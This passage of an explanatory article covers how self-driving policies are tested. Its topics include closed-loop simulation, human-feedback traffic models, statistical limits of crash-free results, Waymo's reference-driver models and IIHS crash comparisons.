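where progress is the distance covered compared with the recorded drive. If the recorded driver passed a cyclist and covered 160 metres, a car that waits behind the bicycle and covers 80 metres scores 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Passing gives a higher average score as long as the chance of a crash is below 37.5 per cent.

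Gao and colleagues designed their training for these conditions. Their corrections taught the policy where to steer and sometimes to speed up, but never to slow down. The car's speed still came from openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle ahead and a set of hand-written rules. The researchers say this separation suits tests with replayed traffic. That is a fair engineering choice, but it means the new training never taught the car to give way.

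### Human feedback for simulated traffic

Simulated drivers that react to the tested car are an improvement only if they react as people do. Pushing into traffic looks safe if every simulated driver brakes for the car, and if none of them ever brakes, the policy may look safe only when it refuses to merge.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, by NVIDIA researchers, presents TrafficRLHF, a framework that uses human preferences to further train existing traffic models to produce traffic that people find realistic. The researchers chose human feedback because it can work with relatively few examples. They also introduced what they call the first dataset for aligning traffic models with people's sense of realism. They report that in tests on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving, the resulting traffic matched human preferences well.

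The feedback here shapes the other road users, not the tested policy. Raters decide what counts as normal traffic but aren't asked whether the ego vehicle behaved considerately. Their preferences could also make the test too easy. A driver who runs a red light may look unrealistic to a rater who rarely sees it happen, and training would then remove behaviour that a safety test needs. The researchers mention the need to balance realism against diversity.

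A developer can check whether simulated drivers behave realistically by comparing them with recordings. If 2 per cent of recorded drivers brake harder than 4 metres per second squared at a junction, roughly 2 per cent of simulated drivers should too. When simulated drivers react to the tested car, the developer can also measure yielding better, by recording how hard the car forces them to brake.

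### An open-loop gain that did not carry over

Seo and Joa's October 2026 experiment with Alpamayo 1.5 shows that an open-loop score can mislead. They tried adjusting the influence of the model's written reasoning with their controller, removing that influence, and halving it throughout. The open-loop test measured how far each plan strayed from the recorded drive in 358 scenes. In the closed-loop test, the car drove for 10 seconds in each of 300 scenes and passed if it stayed on the road and caused no collision.

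| Influence of the written reasoning | Open-loop improvement | Scenes passed, of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 10.3% | 254 | 10 |
| Full (the original model) | — | 252 | 13 |
| Set by the controller | 16.5% | 262 | 7 |

Without the reasoning, the plans came closer to the recorded drives, but the car passed nine fewer scenes and caused eight more collisions. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning often moves a plan slightly off the recorded path, but in a few scenes the car stops only because of it. Those few scenes have little effect on an average of distances. The drop from 252 to 243 scenes passed could be chance, so the result doesn't prove that removing the reasoning makes the car more dangerous. But a developer who saw only the 3.3 per cent figure would have had no warning of the extra collisions.

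Gao and colleagues compared several published systems and found an even wider gap between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop driving.

| System | NAVSIM (PDM score, out of 100) | AlpaSim (out of 1) | HUGSIM (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 |
| openpilot, unchanged | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 |

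The AlpaSim column favors Lao Siji because Gao and colleagues trained it in that simulator and ran the other systems as released. HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator built from recorded streets, gives a fairer comparison because they did no training in it. DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score of the five systems, five points above Lao Siji's, but it does much worse than Lao Siji on HUGSIM. Open-loop tests such as NAVSIM are still useful for catching bad plans with little compute, but a developer shouldn't use them to choose between two good policies.

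### How much ten extra scenes prove

Seo and Joa's controller passed 262 scenes, ten more than the original model. That is 87.3 per cent against 84.0, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. If the two results came from separate sets of 300 scenes, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.873 × 0.127/300 + 0.840 × 0.160/300) = 0.029

so the 95 per cent margin is about 5.6 points either way. The true gain could then be anything from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 8.9.

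But both versions drove the same 300 scenes, so they can be compared more precisely using only the scenes that one passed and the other failed. The number of such scenes could be small or large given the totals of 262 and 252.

| Scenes only the controller passed | Scenes only the original passed | Chance of a gap at least this large if the two are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
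| 30 | 20 | 20% |

In the top row, the controller fixed 10 failures and introduced none, which would be strong evidence that it helps. In the bottom row, it fixed 30 failures but introduced 20, and the gain could easily be luck. Seo and Joa give only the totals, so a reader can't tell which row is closest to what happened. They also drove each scene only once per version. Repeated drives would show how often the same policy passes a scene one time and fails it the next.

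The scenes that only the original policy passed are also worth examining closely. If most of them involve cyclists, a developer may not want the new version even though it passes more scenes overall.

Gao and colleagues compared their systems scene by scene. They also measured the random variation in their scores and concluded that a difference in mean score below 0.020 was too small to interpret, even with three training runs per version. With a single run, the threshold was 0.034.

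### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary scenes seldom bring out a policy's worst driving, so testers train other vehicles to trigger it. But a vehicle rewarded for causing crashes will simply ram the tested car, which reveals nothing about the policy.

*AED* (Qiu, Xu et al., 2025) looks for crashes that the tested policy is responsible for. GPT-4o writes several reward functions for the hostile vehicles. People pick the best and worst using written criteria and videos of the crashes, and GPT-4o improves on the best. *AED* trains a separate group of hostile vehicles for each type of accident, such as a collision during a left lane change, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same type. Finally, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns to score the intended type of crash above other types and above crashes that weren't the policy's fault. *AED* assembles the training pairs for this model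 from its own sorted recordings, so this step is preference learning without human comparisons.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway and a roundabout, with two or three hostile vehicles and three driving policies. The method found more types of failure than an earlier method and caused crashes more often than vehicles trained on expert-written rewards. The tests included no cyclists or pedestrians.

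Filtering crashes by responsibility saves time but builds in a view of what drivers owe others. It may discard a crash with a child who runs into the road, for the same reason that a responsibility discount works badly in that case. People should review a sample of the discarded crashes.

A search shows that a failure exists, but to work out how common it is, the developer also needs to know how often the situation comes up. If a cyclist swerves into the car's path once in 50,000 miles, and the policy hits the cyclist in 2 per cent of such cases, the expected rate is one collision in 2.5 million miles.

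### What a clean record proves

If a policy crashes with probability p in each scene, and the scenes are independent, the chance of seeing no crash in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a crash-free test of 75 scenes, the number Li and Okhrin used for EthicAR, would still be consistent with a crash rate of up to about 4 per cent. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) used 60 AlpaSim scenes in its closed-loop test, so a crash-free result there would be consistent with a rate of up to 5 per cent.

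Fatal crashes are so rare that the same rule requires very long test distances. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in four urban areas, or once every 45 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive three times as far, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 215 million miles.

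By comparison, 75 scenes of 20 seconds at 25 miles per hour add up to about ten miles. It would take nearly a billion such scenes to cover 136 million miles. A large company might manage that, but the resulting fatality rate would be for simulated people, and it would be only as accurate as the simulator's assumptions about how often cyclists swerve and how badly crashes injure them.

### Near misses and reference drivers

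Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so testers can learn from them sooner. The most common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 20 metres behind a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 20/5, or 4 seconds. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) uses the inverse, closing speed divided by gap, which avoids dividing by zero because it is zero when the gap isn't shrinking.

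This also means the measure misses some dangers. A car that follows a metre behind a bicycle at the same speed has a closing speed of zero and appears perfectly safe. So does a car driving parallel to the cyclist, 20 centimetres away. Developers therefore have to report the sideways gap separately.

A policy can also score well on safety by hardly moving. In Gao and colleagues' HUGSIM test, the unchanged openpilot model scored best of seven systems on avoiding collisions and on time to collision, but it completed only 22 per cent of its routes, compared with 54 per cent for Lao Siji.

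A low time to collision doesn't show whether anyone could have done better, so testers use reference-driver models, which estimate how a good human driver would have responded to the same conflict. Waymo (2022) introduced one called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested NIEON and Waymo's software in simulated reconstructions of fatal collisions. Across 16 conflicts, the software removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84 per cent, so less than half as much risk remained with the software as with NIEON. However, this is Waymo's test of its own software on a small number of cases.

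In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor, ReD, short for Reference Driver. According to Waymo (2026), NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also models what the person would do. Schumann and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, set out how it works:

1. The modelled driver estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it is growing, and misses changes that are too small to see.
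2. It predicts several paths for the other vehicle and favours lawful ones, until the vehicle does something that breaks the rules.
3. It accumulates "surprise" as its current plan looks worse.
4. When the surprise reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan that weighs avoiding a crash against staying in lane, keeping up speed and not braking harshly.

In one run, both cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the front car braked hard. The model simulated a delay of 0.6 seconds for noticing the braking, 0.6 for deciding how to respond and 0.2 for moving a foot to the brake. The rear car travelled 21 metres in those 1.4 seconds.

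Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit data on how people respond to a braking vehicle ahead and to an oncoming car that crosses the centre line. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a car that turns into the model's path at a junction. In one version of the oncoming-car test, the model crashed in 82 per cent of runs, and most people in the driving simulator also crashed. This is good evidence that the model is realistic, but it also means that a self-driving car could match the reference driver in that situation and still crash most of the time.

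Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver, the standard in British and United Nations texts. But ReD reproduces the behaviour of participants in driving studies, and fitting their reactions doesn't show that they were careful. All three tests involved only cars. The model measures severity by impact speed, so hitting a cyclist counts no more than hitting a van at the same speed. The tests also began with a sudden conflict, whereas a driver's duty to a child near a school is mostly to slow down before a conflict arises. Waymo says that ReD can model such anticipation, and comparing it with careful drivers passing parked cars and cyclists would be a good way to check.

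### Writing the release rule first

A release rule turns all these measurements into a decision. For passing cyclists, it might require all of the following:

- no collisions in 1,500 held-out passes, which limits the collision rate to about 0.2 per cent;
- a gap of at least 1.5 metres in 98 per cent of passes, with a person reviewing every exception;
- for each group of road users, 95 per cent confidence that risk has not risen by more than 5 per cent;
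- no crash in any staged conflict that the reference driver avoids;
- a blind comparison in which new raters, including people who cycle, don't prefer the old version.

The figures are only examples, and choosing them is partly an ethical decision. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes how Waymo uses a reference driver in roughly this way as part of its acceptance criterion. That method covers conflicts that other road users start, so a developer would need other tests for danger the car itself creates.

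The developer has to set the rule for passing before testing, because repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate policy will pass by chance. If an inadequate policy has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the developer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The rule should therefore also limit the number of attempts and require new scenes after a failure.

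### Waymo's crash record and what it can't explain

Crash records from real roads don't depend on how realistic a simulator is. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the largest independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers in 2026. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, they were in 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

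The main difficulty was making crashes involving self-driving cars comparable with those involving human drivers. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They decided that a person would have reported only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes involving self-driving cars, including 64 with driverless Waymo cars. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

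The advantage over human drivers varied between cities, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, but that rate was based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues show that the advantage also varied between types of road user.

| Crashes | Number for Waymo | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
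|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result is convincing, but the figure for cyclists is consistent with Waymo being either much safer than a human driver or more than three times as dangerous. The figure for fatal crashes is just as uncertain. Waymo had none, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

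Some of the difference in injuries is not due to driving, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them is a lower standard than matching a careful driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* adds that collision counts leave out cars that park in bike lanes, block emergency vehicles or drive past school buses.

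The IIHS study isn't evidence for any particular training method, because it compares Waymo's whole service with human drivers. The service includes the trained software, sensors, maps, remote staff, choice of streets and hand-written safeguards, all of which may have changed over the four years. Such parts can matter a great deal. In Gao and colleagues' AlpaSim test, removing one rule that limits speed behind another vehicle raised the number of scenes scoring zero from about 35 to 103.

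To find out on the road whether a training method such as learning from takeovers makes cars safer, a company would have to run two versions that differ only in that respect, on the same streets over the same period. If one version crashed at Waymo's rate of 1.28 per million miles and the other 20 per cent less often, the company would have to drive each about 280 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Covering that distance with both versions would take more than five years at the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars drove in late 2025. The company could compare training methods far sooner with paired runs in a simulator, provided the simulated cyclists behave like real ones.
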